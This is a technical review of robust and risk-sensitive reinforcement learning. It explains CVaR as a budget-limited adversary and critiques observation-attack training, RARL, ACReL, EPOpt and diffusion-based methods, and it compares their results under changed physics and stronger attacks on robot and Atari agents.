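An agent walks two steps and slips at each with probability 0.1. It earns 10 with no slips (probability 0.81), 5 with one (0.18) and 0 with two (0.01), so its mean return is 9. The worst tenth of outcomes combines the 0.01 probability of earning 0 with 0.09 of the 0.18 probability of earning 5, so the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0.09 × 5 / 0.1 = 4.5.

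The matching adversary has a budget of 10. It can use all of it on the first step, raising the chance of a slip from 0.1 to 1. That leaves nothing for the second step, where the agent slips with the usual probability of 0.1. The expected return is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, as the theorem predicts. If the adversary instead splits the budget evenly, a factor of √10 at each step raises both slip probabilities to about 0.32, and the expected return falls only to 6.8.

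If the limit of 10 applied to each step separately, the adversary could make both slips certain and force a return of 0. Its factors would multiply to 100, the trajectory budget for α = 0.01, and the CVaR at that level is also 0. Chow and colleagues point out that this makes robust control with separate limits at each step very conservative.

The percentile objective reweights the simulator's distribution, so it cannot give any weight to a model with zero probability. If every simulated cart has a mass of 1, no value of α will train the agent on a cart of mass 2. In worst-case robust control, the designer can add that cart to the uncertainty set.

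The fifth step of the proof also requires an adversary that can remember the episode so far. In the formal statement by Chow and colleagues, each factor depends only on the time, the current state and the next state, which is not always enough. Suppose an agent earns one point for each head in two fair coin tosses, and the state before the second toss does not record the first result. At α = 0.75 the CVaR is 2/3. An adversary without memory can reduce the expected return only to 5/6, because it cannot limit its interference with the second toss to episodes in which the first came up heads. The theorem holds if the state records the relevant history or the adversary remembers it.

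Chow and colleagues also tested a cautious policy on a map with errors. An agent crossed a grid with 80 obstacles, each of which had a 50% chance of having moved one cell since training. In 400 runs, the policy trained on the mean failed more than 120 times, and the cautious policy, trained at α = 0.11, failed 5 times. On successful runs, the cautious policy's average cost was 18.9, compared with 18.1 for the policy trained on the mean. The theorem does not cover this test, because a moved obstacle can cause a crash where the original map made one impossible. The cautious policy takes longer routes that are less likely to end in a collision, and this evidently helped even when obstacles had moved.

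### Does training on observation attacks optimise CVaR?

Pattanaik and colleagues present their adversarial training as equivalent to robust control. They define the goal as the expected return over the worst α percentile, and relate α to the attack size ε. If this were right, an engineer could set the level of caution by choosing ε. The theorem above comes closest to justifying this, but their paper does not cite it, and several of the theorem's conditions fail.

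The paper's formula considers the worst fraction α of a set of transition models, such as carts of different masses, but the training uses only the default physics. With a single model, the worst fraction is always that model, so the formula reduces to the ordinary expected return for any α.

Even if the worst fraction is taken over episodes, it may not include every episode that an observation attack can produce. The attack changes the agent's actions but not the transition probabilities. A double DQN agent that always takes its top-ranked action has zero probability of pushing the cart the wrong way in a state where it ranks the correct push highest, and the attack makes the wrong push certain. Reweighting the agent's normal episodes cannot reproduce this, because multiplying a probability of zero by any factor leaves it at zero.

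The budget also differs, because the attacker can use the whole of ε at every step, however much it has already used. Even if each attack only doubled the probability of a bad event, these factors of two could multiply to about 10³⁰ over 100 steps, and the matching α would be too small to be meaningful.

Nor is there a formula that converts ε into α. Return to the agent that slips with probability 0.1, and suppose that this is the risk when it walks. An attack of a certain size makes it run at both steps instead. The equivalent α depends entirely on what happens when it runs:

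| When the agent runs | Expected attacked return | Level at which the walking agent's CVaR is the same |
|---|---|---|
| It slips half the time | 5 | α = 0.2 |
| It always slips | 0 | α = 0.01 or less |
| It always falls off a cliff, for a return of −100 | −100 | none |

The attack has the same ε in all three rows. If ε is too small to change the agent's action, the matching level is α = 1. One could still measure the attacked return for a particular agent and find the matching α, but that α would change as the agent learned.

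Pattanaik and colleagues also seem to have reversed the relationship between attack strength and α. They write that "higher adversary magnitude corresponds to optimization for higher α worst percentile". But by their definition, a higher α includes more of the good outcomes and gives a milder objective, so a stronger attack should correspond to a lower α.

Even an attack that produced exactly the worst tenth of episodes might not make the agent maximise CVaR. EPOpt updates its policy on the episodes it has just collected, so the choice of episodes changes what it optimises. But Q-learning still optimises the ordinary expected return if the replay buffer holds true states.

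Pattanaik and colleagues do not offer a proof. In their conclusion, they leave to future work the theoretical relationship between the attacks and robustness to changed physics.

The claim makes more sense as a heuristic for collecting bad episodes. EPOpt collects them by varying the physical parameters, but Pattanaik and colleagues object that this sampling becomes difficult when many parameters are uncertain. An attack that fools the agent produces bad episodes without requiring a choice of parameters, though they will not be the worst α of any particular set of episodes. Experiments would have to show whether training on them helps, since an α calculated from ε would not.

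### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

Pattanaik and colleagues were partly reacting to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017), which describes a method usually known as RARL. Its adversary is a second learner that pushes on the robot, at the foot in the hopper task and at the middle of the pole in the pole-balancing task. The idea is that many errors in a simulator act like extra forces. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, there will be additional drag on the robot where it touches the ground.

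The two learners take turns:

1. Hold the adversary fixed and train the agent for some rounds to maximise its return under the adversary's forces.
2. Hold the agent fixed and train the adversary for some rounds, with the agent's reward multiplied by −1 as its own.
3. Repeat.

An adversary trained on whole episodes can learn to set up a fall several steps ahead, which the one-step attacks on observations cannot do. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 agents per task with RARL and 50 with only its underlying algorithm, TRPO. When tested without adversarial forces, the RARL agents had a higher average return on four simulated robots and about the same return on the easy pole task.

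Pinto and colleagues also start from the CVaR objective. They argue that an adversary minimising the agent's reward will sample episodes from the worst percentile, and they use its maximum force in place of α. This substitution has the right direction, since a stronger adversary corresponds to a lower percentile and an adversary with no strength gives ordinary training. They warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the agent from succeeding.

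RARL's link to CVaR is still informal, because its adversary applies forces to the robot rather than multiplying probabilities. These forces are limited at every step, but they can send the robot into states it would never otherwise reach. RARL is better described as a max-min method in which the set M contains every way of applying the permitted forces.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) reports that later studies found RARL can be unstable and fail to converge, even in simple linear problems with quadratic costs. The paper also repeats the criticism that RARL has no explicit model of risk and so cannot reliably avoid catastrophes.

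### ACReL and the price of a proof

Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues (2021), in *ACREL*, built a game in which the adversary has exactly the powers that the theorem requires. The name stands for Adversarial CVaR Reinforcement Learning. At each step:

1. The agent chooses an action in its current state.
2. The adversary sees the probabilities of the possible next states and how much of its budget is left.
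3. It multiplies each probability by a factor no larger than the remaining budget.
4. The environment draws the next state from the altered probabilities.
5. The remaining budget is divided by the factor for the state that actually occurred.

With a budget of 10 in the slipping example, the adversary can multiply the probability of the first slip by 10. If that slip occurs, the budget is divided by 10, leaving a budget of 1, which allows no further changes. If a state occurs that the adversary had made less likely, the budget grows because it is divided by a factor below 1.

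Godbout and colleagues argue that at an equilibrium of this game, where neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy, the agent's policy has the highest possible CVaR at α = 1/budget. They also argue that at a near-equilibrium, where neither player can gain more than a given margin this way, the agent's CVaR is within that margin of the best. The budget therefore translates directly into a percentile, unlike ε or a force in newtons.

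For the guarantee to hold, the trainer must be able to read and alter the transition probabilities. That is possible in a small grid world or a simulator built for the purpose, but a standard physics simulator computes one next state from the forces and has no list of probabilities to edit. Godbout and colleagues say that other kinds of disturbance can be used in practice, but without the guarantee. The method would then be similar to RARL again.

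ACReL was tested on a grid where the shortest route to the goal runs beside lava and 10% of the agent's moves are random. Adversary budgets of 1, 25 and 100 correspond to α = 1, 0.04 and 0.01. As α fell, the agents kept further from the lava. At α = 0.04 they came closer to the reference policy than agents trained with IQN-CVaR, an established method that learns the whole distribution of returns. At the other two levels, both methods were slightly too cautious, and some training runs of each failed. The adversary used much of its budget at the start, where the agent was close to the lava, and intervened less in safer parts of the grid to build the budget up again.

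### Finding the best policy

The theorem about the adversary concerns the CVaR of a given policy. Finding the policy with the highest CVaR is harder, because the best action may depend on the rewards collected so far. Chow and colleagues proposed adding the current risk level to the state. This level starts at α and is multiplied by the adversary's factor after each transition. They gave a Bellman equation for the enlarged state and presented theorems that solving it yields the best policy for every α at once.

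Those theorems are wrong. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with a single decision. The agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. In state 2 it earns 10. In state 1 it can either earn 0 for certain or take a gamble with a 40% chance of −50 and a 60% chance of 100. The objective is CVaR at α = 0.5.

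If the agent plays safe, the worst half of its outcomes are all 0, so its CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of −50 with probability 0.2 and 10 with probability 0.3, so its CVaR is (−10 + 3)/0.5 = −14. Playing safe is best, with a value of 0, but the method of Chow and colleagues computes a value of 4.

The error arises because the Bellman equation reverses the order of the moves. In the true problem, the agent commits to a policy and the adversary responds. Against the safe policy, the adversary moves all the probability to state 1, and against the gamble, it keeps some of its budget to make the loss more likely. In the Bellman equation, the adversary has to divide its budget between the starting states before the agent chooses, and its best division leaves the agent with 4. Chow and colleagues had assumed that the order makes no difference.

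Hau and colleagues confirmed that the decomposition correctly evaluates a fixed policy, so CVaR can still be interpreted as a limited adversary. Methods that add the accumulated reward, rather than the risk level, to the state are also unaffected. Their drawback is that the accumulated reward is continuous and has no natural limits, whereas the risk level stays between 0 and 1.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explained the failure in more detail. When a policy's actions depend on the risk level, the computed value can be higher than the policy's true CVaR but never lower, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. They also found a problem in which no single policy of this kind is optimal at every starting α, and recommended training a separate policy for each risk level.

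These findings affect both ACReL's experiments and its proof. The reference policies in the experiments came from the method of Chow and colleagues, so they may not have been optimal. The counterexample also reveals a gap in the proof. When the draw of the starting state is treated as a transition and the adversary has a budget of 2, the game has no equilibrium if the agent must commit to one action. If the agent can randomise, there is an equilibrium in which it gambles 10% of the time and the expected return is 4. But the CVaR of that policy is −1.4, which is worse than that of always playing safe.

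The discrepancy arises because ACReL's adversary can alter the environment's randomness but not the agent's, while CVaR counts both. The proof therefore works for agents that do not randomise, if an equilibrium exists, but ACReL's experiments used PPO, which trains randomised policies.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

A designer may want to guard against bad luck but also doubt the assumed probabilities. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Ni and Lai (2024) combined the two objectives by maximising the lowest CVaR over a set of models. In one version, the true probability of each transition may be up to K times the assumed one. They argue that this problem is equivalent to ordinary CVaR at the stricter level α/K.

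The rule treats a limit per step as a limit per trajectory. In the slipping example, let α = 0.1 and K = 2. The rule gives the CVaR at 0.05, which is 4. But if the true slip probability is 0.2 at both steps, the agent slips twice in 4% of episodes, and its CVaR at 0.1 is only 3. The rule is correct if K limits the product of the errors over the whole episode. Ni and Lai also solve the resulting problem with the value iteration of Chow and colleagues, so their solution also has that algorithm's error.

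### Certificates for risk-averse returns under attack

None of these results shows how a risk-averse objective behaves under an observation attack. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, September 2026) addresses that question by computing certificates, which are lower bounds on an agent's performance that hold under any attack within the budget.

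Their measure of performance is exponential utility instead of CVaR:

U = (1/β) log( expected value of exp(βR) )

Here R is the return and β is a negative number. For β near zero, U is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so a more negative β penalises variation more heavily. Exponential utility can also be interpreted as a game in which an adversary may reweight the episodes in any way, but incurs a penalty that grows with the distance between the new probabilities and the old ones. With CVaR, the adversary incurs no penalty but can reweight the episodes only up to a fixed limit.

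Li and colleagues get around the problem of zero probabilities by adding random noise to every observation before the agent acts on it. A noisy agent already has some chance of taking each action that a small attack could induce. Shifting the observation then changes the probabilities of different episodes by a limited amount, which brings an observation attack much closer to the adversary in the theorem. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the attack moves one observation by at most ε, the share of probability that can move from some episodes to others is at most

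2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For ε = σ this is 38%. Suppose the agent in the slipping example is such a noisy agent. The worst that could happen is for 38% of the probability to move from episodes that return 10 to episodes that return 0:

| | Mean return | Exponential utility at β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9.0 | 8.4 |
| Guaranteed under attack | 5.2 | 3.3 |

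Li and colleagues estimate the bound from sampled episodes by solving a small optimisation problem, then lower it to allow for sampling error at 99% confidence. The guarantee weakens quickly as the attack grows, and the share is already 95% at ε = 4σ.

The budget formally covers the whole episode, like the trajectory budget above. But to make the calculation possible, Li and colleagues assume that the attacker perturbs only the first observation. They argue that this captures long-term effects because an early mistake influences everything that follows, and they cite earlier work that reduced attacks on the expected reward to a similar form. For their own objective, this simplification remains an assumption, so the certificates do not clearly cover an attacker who waits for a vulnerable moment.

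Agents were trained at several values of β and certified on a spacecraft-landing task, the cart-pole and a machine-maintenance problem. Moderately risk-averse training generally gave higher certified bounds than training on the mean, especially for larger attacks. This was true even when the bound was on the mean return. In the landing task, the bounds improved as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 but dropped at −0.8.

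The maintenance problem suggests why. A machine wears out gradually, and the agent decides when to repair it. A repair costs 2, but waiting until the machine fails costs 5. A risk-averse agent repairs earlier, so a breakdown is less likely when a reading makes the machine look slightly healthier than it is. An extremely risk-averse agent repairs so early that the repairs cost more than they save.

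Pattanaik and colleagues proposed in 2017 that training under observation attacks makes an agent risk-averse. Li and colleagues found evidence for the reverse, that training an agent to be risk-averse can make it harder to harm with these attacks. But their results are guaranteed bounds for agents with added noise, and a higher bound does not always mean a higher return under a real attack.

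## Performance when the physics changes

Pattanaik and colleagues retrained their agents on false observations, then tested them without false observations in a simulator with changed physics. They compared the retrained agents with ordinary ones that had trained for the same number of steps. Both groups had trained only on the default physics. Each score is an average return over 100 episodes at one setting of the physics, with four random seeds.

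The cart-pole experiments varied the mass of the cart and the length of the pole. The retrained agent kept the pole up for longer than the ordinary agent over a wide range of both. The ordinary agent's returns all look the same on the colour scale of the main figure, so the appendix plots them again on a finer scale.

The mountain car tests, in which the agent loses one point per step for up to 500 steps, varied the engine's power and a second property. The gains lie in a band along the diagonal of the map, where the engine has just enough power to get the car up the hill. On one side of the band the engine is too weak for better training to help, and on the other it is so strong that the car reaches the goal easily. An average over the whole map would therefore depend on how many impossible and easy settings the tester had included.

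The hopper and the half-cheetah, which learned with DDPG, also earned higher returns after retraining when the properties of their bodies changed.

### What the colour maps leave open

Pattanaik and colleagues present all these results as colour maps, with no table of returns and no measure of variation across the four seeds. Readers can see where the retrained agent did better, but not by how much.

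The retrained agents also had high returns at the default physics on the cart-pole and the mountain car, which Pattanaik and colleagues credit to the retraining. This complicates the claim about robustness, because retraining could raise returns under both default and changed physics without making an agent less sensitive to the change. For example, an ordinary agent might earn 100 on the default cart and 60 on one twice as heavy, while a retrained agent earns 150 and 110. The retrained agent earns more on both carts, but each agent loses 40 points when the mass doubles.

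A more serious gap is that no agent trained on plain random noise. A third group, retrained for the same number of steps under random perturbations of the same size, would have shown whether it matters that the perturbations are harmful. *Crossing The Gap* (2020) compared, on three tasks, ways of preparing agents in simulation for reality, and found that pushing the robot with random forces worked at least as well as varying the simulator's physics. But Glossop and colleagues found that noise on the dynamics helped only slightly and noise on the observations did harm, so it is hard to guess how this third group would have done.

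The tests also didn't include observation attacks on the retrained agents, so the 2017 results don't show whether the agents had become harder to fool. Without knowing this, it is harder to explain why they coped with new physics.

### Other disturbances during training

Training with other kinds of disturbance has also helped agents cope with changed physics. Pinto and colleagues trained their RARL agents against adversarial forces at the standard mass and friction, then tested them with both varied. The agents earned more than the baseline for most combinations. *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning* reports a similar benefit from training on adversarial perturbations in four continuous control tasks. Pattanaik and colleagues object that the paper compares the highest return among several agents instead of the average, which favours a method whose results vary a lot, as this one's did.

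Adversarial forces are easier to justify than false observations as training for changed physics. An extra force can have the same effect as an error in the physics, while an agent given false observations still moves only in ways the default robot can.

Vinitsky (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, reports that training against a single adversary does not consistently make an agent robust to changed physics, even when the adversary applies forces. Training against a population of adversaries, with one drawn at random each time, worked better. It did about as well as domain randomisation, the standard practice of training on physics drawn at random from a chosen range.

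### A mass that training left out

EPOpt trains on varied physics directly, so it is likely to be weak against changes in a property that the designer forgot to vary. To test this on the hopper, Rajeswaran and colleagues fixed the torso mass at 6 in every training model, varied the friction, damping and joint inertia as before, and then tested the policy at other masses.

The policy (with α = 0.1) performed well over a broad range of masses, though the range was broader when training included different masses. By contrast, hoppers trained with TRPO on a single model, with a torso mass of 3, 6 or 9, fell over when the mass was even slightly different.

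One plausible reason is that physical properties overlap in their effects. Greater inertia in a joint makes the leg respond more slowly to the same torque, and a heavier torso has a similar effect on the whole body. An agent that has learned to handle one may be partly ready for the other. The experiment didn't include an ensemble trained at α = 1 for comparison, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the low α.

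A later paper, *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), found that two ordinary algorithms, A2C and PPO, generalised better overall than their EPOpt versions. EPOpt helped only when combined with PPO, on tasks with continuous actions, and with one of the two network designs. The original result may come from the conditions that suit EPOpt best, since the hopper has continuous actions and TRPO is closely related to PPO.

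*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) tested EPOpt and RARL on a simulated drone that carries a load on a flexible cable. The familiar conditions had loads of up to 0.25 kg and cables of up to 0.5 metres. The changed conditions had a load of 0.5 kg, a cable of 1 metre, and random forces that could be twice as strong. The error is the distance between the load's actual and intended positions.

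| Training | Crashes, changed conditions | Error, changed conditions (cm) | Error, familiar conditions (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |

EPOpt was much safer than plain PPO but hardly better than domain randomisation, and it was less accurate in familiar conditions. On this task, then, focusing on the worst episodes added little to training on varied physics. The errors leave out episodes that ended in a crash, so they flatter the methods that crash often. (The paper also says that the crash rates come from 20 episodes, which cannot produce 12% or 16%.)

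RAPO, Kim and Sreenath's own method, trains more often in simulators where the agent expects low returns, but limits how far the mixture of simulators can depart from the original. Kim and Sreenath also tested all five methods on a simulated walking robot, scaling its mass, inertia, friction and motor torque by factors from 0.5 to 1.5. PPO's performance collapsed outside the training range of 0.8 to 1.2, and domain randomisation only slowed the decline. RARL was unstable, and EPOpt was conservative.

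The widest comparison so far also favours training on the kind of change the agent will face. *RobustRLlib* (2026) tested 14 robust methods and two standard ones under 44 kinds and sizes of disturbance. Soft actor-critic with domain randomisation performed best when the physics changed, and a version of PPO trained against a learned observation attack performed best when the observations or actions were disturbed.

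### Why it might carry over

There are at least three explanations for the 2017 gains, and each makes different predictions.

Retraining may have made the policy smoother, so that its actions change less when the observation changes a little. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) offers some support for this. It trained agents to make their actions predictable and less varied, and on six locomotion tasks they coped better than the baselines with changed mass and with noise on actions or observations. One could test this explanation on the 2017 agents by measuring how much a small error in the observation changes the action before and after retraining. If a retrained agent balances a heavier cart but is just as easy to fool as before, smoothness does not explain the improvement. The results of Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that this could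 well be true of double DQN.

Alternatively, the retrained agents may have done better because they had more practice recovering from bad positions. To test this directly, one could record the states that the attacked agent visits and start an ordinary agent's training episodes from them, without any attack. If that agent does as well as the retrained agents on the heavier cart, the wider range of states is enough to explain the gain.

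However, visiting a wider variety of states does not always help. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, an unrestrained adversary pushed a walking robot into a wide range of states, but many were useless because the torso was low and tilted and the robot was barely moving. The paper's method penalises the adversary for attacking when the robot is already close to falling. The robot then visited a narrower range of states, and the full method earned higher average returns when the mass, friction and similar properties changed. So if coverage explains the gains, the agent probably needs practice in states from which it can still recover.

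The third explanation is caution. An agent that keeps a wide safety margin has more room for error when the physics changes, but it should earn less when nothing has changed, as EPOpt's hopper did at low α. The cart-pole is a poor test of this because every step with the pole up earns the same reward, however cautious the agent is. On the mountain car, caution would lower the return, because an extra swing to build up speed takes more steps. The high returns at the default physics therefore count against caution, unless the ordinary agent was badly trained. The hopper and the half-cheetah would be better tests because one could compare the agents' speeds on the default physics.

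A control group with random noise would help here too. Random errors also lead the agent into unusual states, so if the gain comes from variety alone, noise that causes as many mistakes as the adversary does should produce most of it.

### Generating bad trajectories with a diffusion model

*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, September 2025) introduces AD-RRL, another method with the same goal. It also trains only on default physics, but it gets its bad experience from a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data and can then turn pure noise into a new example in many small steps. Here, each example is a trajectory, which is a sequence of states, actions and rewards.

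Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the default environment and store what happens.
2. Train the diffusion model to imitate the stored trajectories, and train a second network to predict a trajectory's return.
3. Generate new trajectories, each from a real starting state. At every denoising step, shift the states in the direction that lowers the predicted return, while keeping the actions consistent with the policy.
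4. Train the policy on the generated trajectories with A2C.

The size of the shift comes from the dual form of CVaR, in which an adversary may multiply the probability of a trajectory by at most 1/α. Foffano and colleagues divide this budget equally among the N denoising steps. Measured in standard deviations of the noise at that step, each shift is

√(2 ln(1/α) / N)

With α = 0.1 and 100 steps, that is about 0.21.

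The link to CVaR is loose because the proof establishes the limit of 1/α only at the centre of each shifted distribution, and trajectories further out exceed it. In the simplest case, where the return is a sum of equal and independent normal contributions from all the steps, α = 0.1 lowers the average return by 2.15 standard deviations. The true CVaR at that level is only 1.75 standard deviations below the mean, so the agent is in effect training for about the worst 4% of returns.

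Each generated trajectory is also only 10 steps long, whereas a hopper episode can last 1,000. The adversary gets a new budget for each of these trajectories, so over a whole episode it is much stronger than the CVaR adversary, which gets only one.

Foffano and colleagues compared AD-RRL with six other methods after 1.5 million training steps. PolyGRAD is the same kind of diffusion method without the adversarial shift. M2TD3 trains for the worst case within a set of physical models, CVaR-PPO limits the risk of low returns, and DR-PPO uses domain randomisation. TRPO and PPO have no special protection. The average returns on the default physics were:

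| Method | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD-RRL | 3,280 | 4,126 | 4,358 |
| PolyGRAD | 3,347 | 3,879 | 3,489 |
| TRPO | 3,270 | 2,015 | 3,091 |
| PPO | 2,999 | 2,408 | 1,894 |
| CVaR-PPO | 2,596 | 2,173 | 2,164 |
| DR-PPO | 2,316 | 2,429 | 2,385 |
| M2TD3 | 362 | 3,117 | 2,948 |

The paper reports the results under changed physics only as curves. The tests varied mass, friction and gravity for the hopper and half-cheetah, mass and friction for the walker, motor strength for a robot arm, and the masses and gravity for a pole on a cart. AD-RRL matched or beat the other methods in most of these tests.

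Much of that lead already exists on the default physics, as the table shows. M2TD3 never learned to hop properly, so its hopper results aren't evidence about worst-case training. The comparison with PolyGRAD on the hopper is the most informative. PolyGRAD does slightly better than AD-RRL on the default physics and worse when the physics changes, so a generally better policy can't explain AD-RRL's advantage under changed physics. Like the 2017 experiments, these lack a noise control, which a version of AD-RRL with shifts in random directions would have provided.

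Even when the methods without a diffusion model had twice as many training steps, AD-RRL matched or beat them on average. The exception was on the walker, where M2TD3 matched AD-RRL on the default physics and beat it when the physics changed. Some of the other methods became less robust with the extra training, which Foffano and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the default physics. But AD-RRL took 3 days and 20 hours on a data-centre GPU, while PPO took half an hour on a laptop.

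AD-RRL's returns drop under extreme changes, such as a very heavy cart. Foffano and colleagues suspect this is because the diffusion model learns from the default physics, so the bad trajectories it generates are still plausible under that physics. It would seldom generate the movements of a cart far heavier than any in its data.

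## Performance against attacks not used in training

Changed physics does not adapt to the agent, but an attacker can. An agent that copes with the attack it trained on may still fail under a different one. How much of its protection carries over depends on how the new attack differs from the old, and there are four grades of difference:

| Grade | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Larger budget | The attack may change the observation by more | Training at ε = 0.05, testing at ε = 0.1 |
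| Another algorithm | The method of search, within the same budget | Training on one gradient step, testing on twenty |
| An attacker trained against this agent | A learner practises on the finished agent for many episodes | Reinforcement learning with the agent's losses as the reward |
| Another part of the system | The attack reaches something that training left alone | Training on false GPS readings, testing on a false gyroscope |

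Let W_ε(π) be the lowest expected return that any observation attack with budget ε can force on policy π. An agent with a high W_ε(π) keeps a high expected return against every attack with that budget, including one trained against it. It may still fail under a larger budget, because W_ε(π) can only fall or stay the same as ε grows, since a larger budget permits every attack that a smaller one does. W_ε(π) also guarantees nothing about attacks on the motors or on a sensor that the budget does not cover.

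Nobody can compute the worst-case return W_ε(π) for a real robot, and a test under one attack gives only an upper bound on it. An agent that earns 2,500 under a weak attack may earn only 40 in the worst case. Protection against strong attacks should therefore carry over to weaker ones, but there is no reason to expect the reverse.

There is little evidence on attack budgets larger than the one used in training. The main example so far is the half-cheetah agents of Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, which did noticeably worse when the budget was much larger. Most of the experiments below concern the other three grades.

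### Two attacks that do without the agent's critic

To get round the weaknesses of the agent's own critic, Zhang and colleagues built two attacks in 2020 that do without it.

The Robust Sarsa attack trains a new critic for the finished agent:

1. Freeze the agent, run it, and record its states, actions and rewards.
2. Fit a critic Q to these records with the Bellman equation, using the actions that the agent actually took. (This is the Sarsa algorithm, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action.)
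3. While fitting, penalise the critic if its estimate changes sharply when the action changes slightly.
4. Follow this critic's gradient to a harmful observation, with the true state held fixed.

Steps 2 and 3 together minimise

Σ [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + λ Σ max over â of [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]²

where â ranges over actions close to a, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty keeps the attack from following spurious slopes in the critic.

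The maximal action difference attack has no critic at all. It looks for the observation that changes the agent's behaviour most. If the agent draws each component of its action from a normal distribution with mean μᵢ and a fixed standard deviation σᵢ, the attack maximises

Σᵢ (μᵢ(ŝ) − μᵢ(s))² / σᵢ²

A shift of 0.2 in a component with a standard deviation of 0.1 counts as 4, while a shift of 0.5 in a component with a standard deviation of 0.5 counts as 1. The distance and its gradient are both zero at ŝ = s, so the search needs random noise to start.

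Both attacks belong to the grade of attacks that use a different algorithm from the one used in training but stay within the same budget. Robust Sarsa comes close to the next grade because it fits its critic to the agent under attack, but it still chooses each false observation separately.

### The results from 2020

Zhang and colleagues trained PPO agents with an attack on half or all of the training steps. They then tested each agent under five attacks: the training attack, random noise, the two new attacks, and a combination of the new ones. The attacked return below is the lowest of the five.

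| Robot | Training | Clean return | Attacked return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Ordinary | 3,168 | 733 |
| Hopper | Half the steps attacked | 174 | 42 |
| Hopper | All steps attacked | 6 | 4 |
| Walker2d | Ordinary | 4,620 | 914 |
| Walker2d | Half the steps attacked | −11 | −12 |
| Humanoid | Ordinary | 5,271 | 884 |
| Humanoid | Half the steps attacked | 234 | 98 |

These poor results are weak evidence about whether protection transfers to new attacks, because the half-attacked hopper had hardly learned to hop. With no attacker present, it earned about 5% of the ordinary agent's return, so it had no protection to transfer.

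Training also used a poor attack, which searched for the observation with the lowest V(ŝ). Zhang and colleagues themselves consider this approach unsuitable for observation attacks. The result is therefore weak evidence against the method of Pattanaik and colleagues, who used neither PPO nor this attack.

The tests on DDPG agents are closer to the 2017 method, because Pattanaik and colleagues used DDPG. For each kind of training, Zhang and colleagues trained 11 agents per task and reported the one with the median return under attack. The tasks were the hopper, the walker, a four-legged robot (Ant), a pole on a cart with continuous pushes (inverted pendulum) and a robot arm (Reacher). Returns on Reacher are always negative.

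| Task | Ordinary: clean | Ordinary: attacked | Half attacked: clean | Half attacked: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,487 | 142 | 1,522 | 31 |
| Hopper | 3,302 | 606 | 2,694 | 41 |
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 92 | 1,000 | 39 |
| Reacher | −4.4 | −27.9 | −5.2 | −25.8 |
| Walker2d | 1,870 | 790 | 1,818 | 837 |

The clean returns for the half-attacked agents come from the paper's appendix. The table in the main text gives these agents the same clean returns and standard deviations as the ordinary agents on all five tasks, which must be a copying error. In the appendix, their clean return on the hopper is about 600 points lower than the ordinary agents'.

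This time, the agents attacked on half of their training steps could do their tasks. Under attack, their returns were lower than the ordinary agents' on three tasks and slightly higher on two. The hopper agent did even worse when every training step was attacked, with a return of 973 without an attack and 24 under attack.

The appendix also lists the return under each attack separately. For the hopper:

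| Attack | Ordinary agent | Half-attacked agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,302 | 2,694 |
| Random noise | 3,086 | 2,316 |
| The agent's own critic | 2,504 | 1,789 |
| Maximal action difference | 2,745 | 1,497 |
| Robust Sarsa | 606 | 41 |

The half-attacked agent did worse than the ordinary one even under the critic-based attack, the kind it had trained on. Training had given this agent no protection, so the hopper result isn't a failure of transfer either. On Ant, Reacher and Walker2d, the half-attacked agents did slightly better than the ordinary ones under the critic-based attack, but by margins much smaller than the variation between episodes.

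On the inverted pendulum, the ordinary agent kept its full return of 1,000 under four of the five attacks, but Robust Sarsa reduced it to 92. Testing with only the other four attacks would have missed this weakness.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Atari agents trained with Behzadan and Munir's method, which attacks half of the video frames during training. Attacks could change each pixel by at most one brightness level, and the test attack used ten gradient steps.

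| Game | Ordinary: clean | Ordinary: attacked | Half attacked: clean | Half attacked: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −21 | 10 | −21 |
| Freeway | 34 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 | 56 | 1,126 | 9 |

Behzadan and Munir's own test on Pong found an improvement from −21 to −5. This test found no improvement on Pong or Freeway, and the agent lost half of its clean score on Pong. The attacked scores on both games are at or near the bottom of the scale, so the test could have detected an improvement but not a further decline.

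### Attackers that plan over the episode

All of these attacks choose one false observation at a time. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues replaced the search with a second reinforcement learner, which receives the true state at each step and chooses a perturbation within the budget. Its reward is the negative of the agent's reward.

This works because the agent is frozen, so the agent and its environment together form an ordinary Markov decision process for the attacker, in which each perturbation leads to a reward and a next state. The agent's return under the optimal policy for this process equals W_ε(π). A neural network trained on a limited number of episodes only approximates that policy, although it is trained on the right objective.

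In the earlier example of the stumble and the cliff, the critic-based attack chose the stumble. A learned attacker would choose the turn, because that turn led the agent over the cliff in training. The learned attacker also doesn't need access to the agent's weights, since it learns by running the agent.
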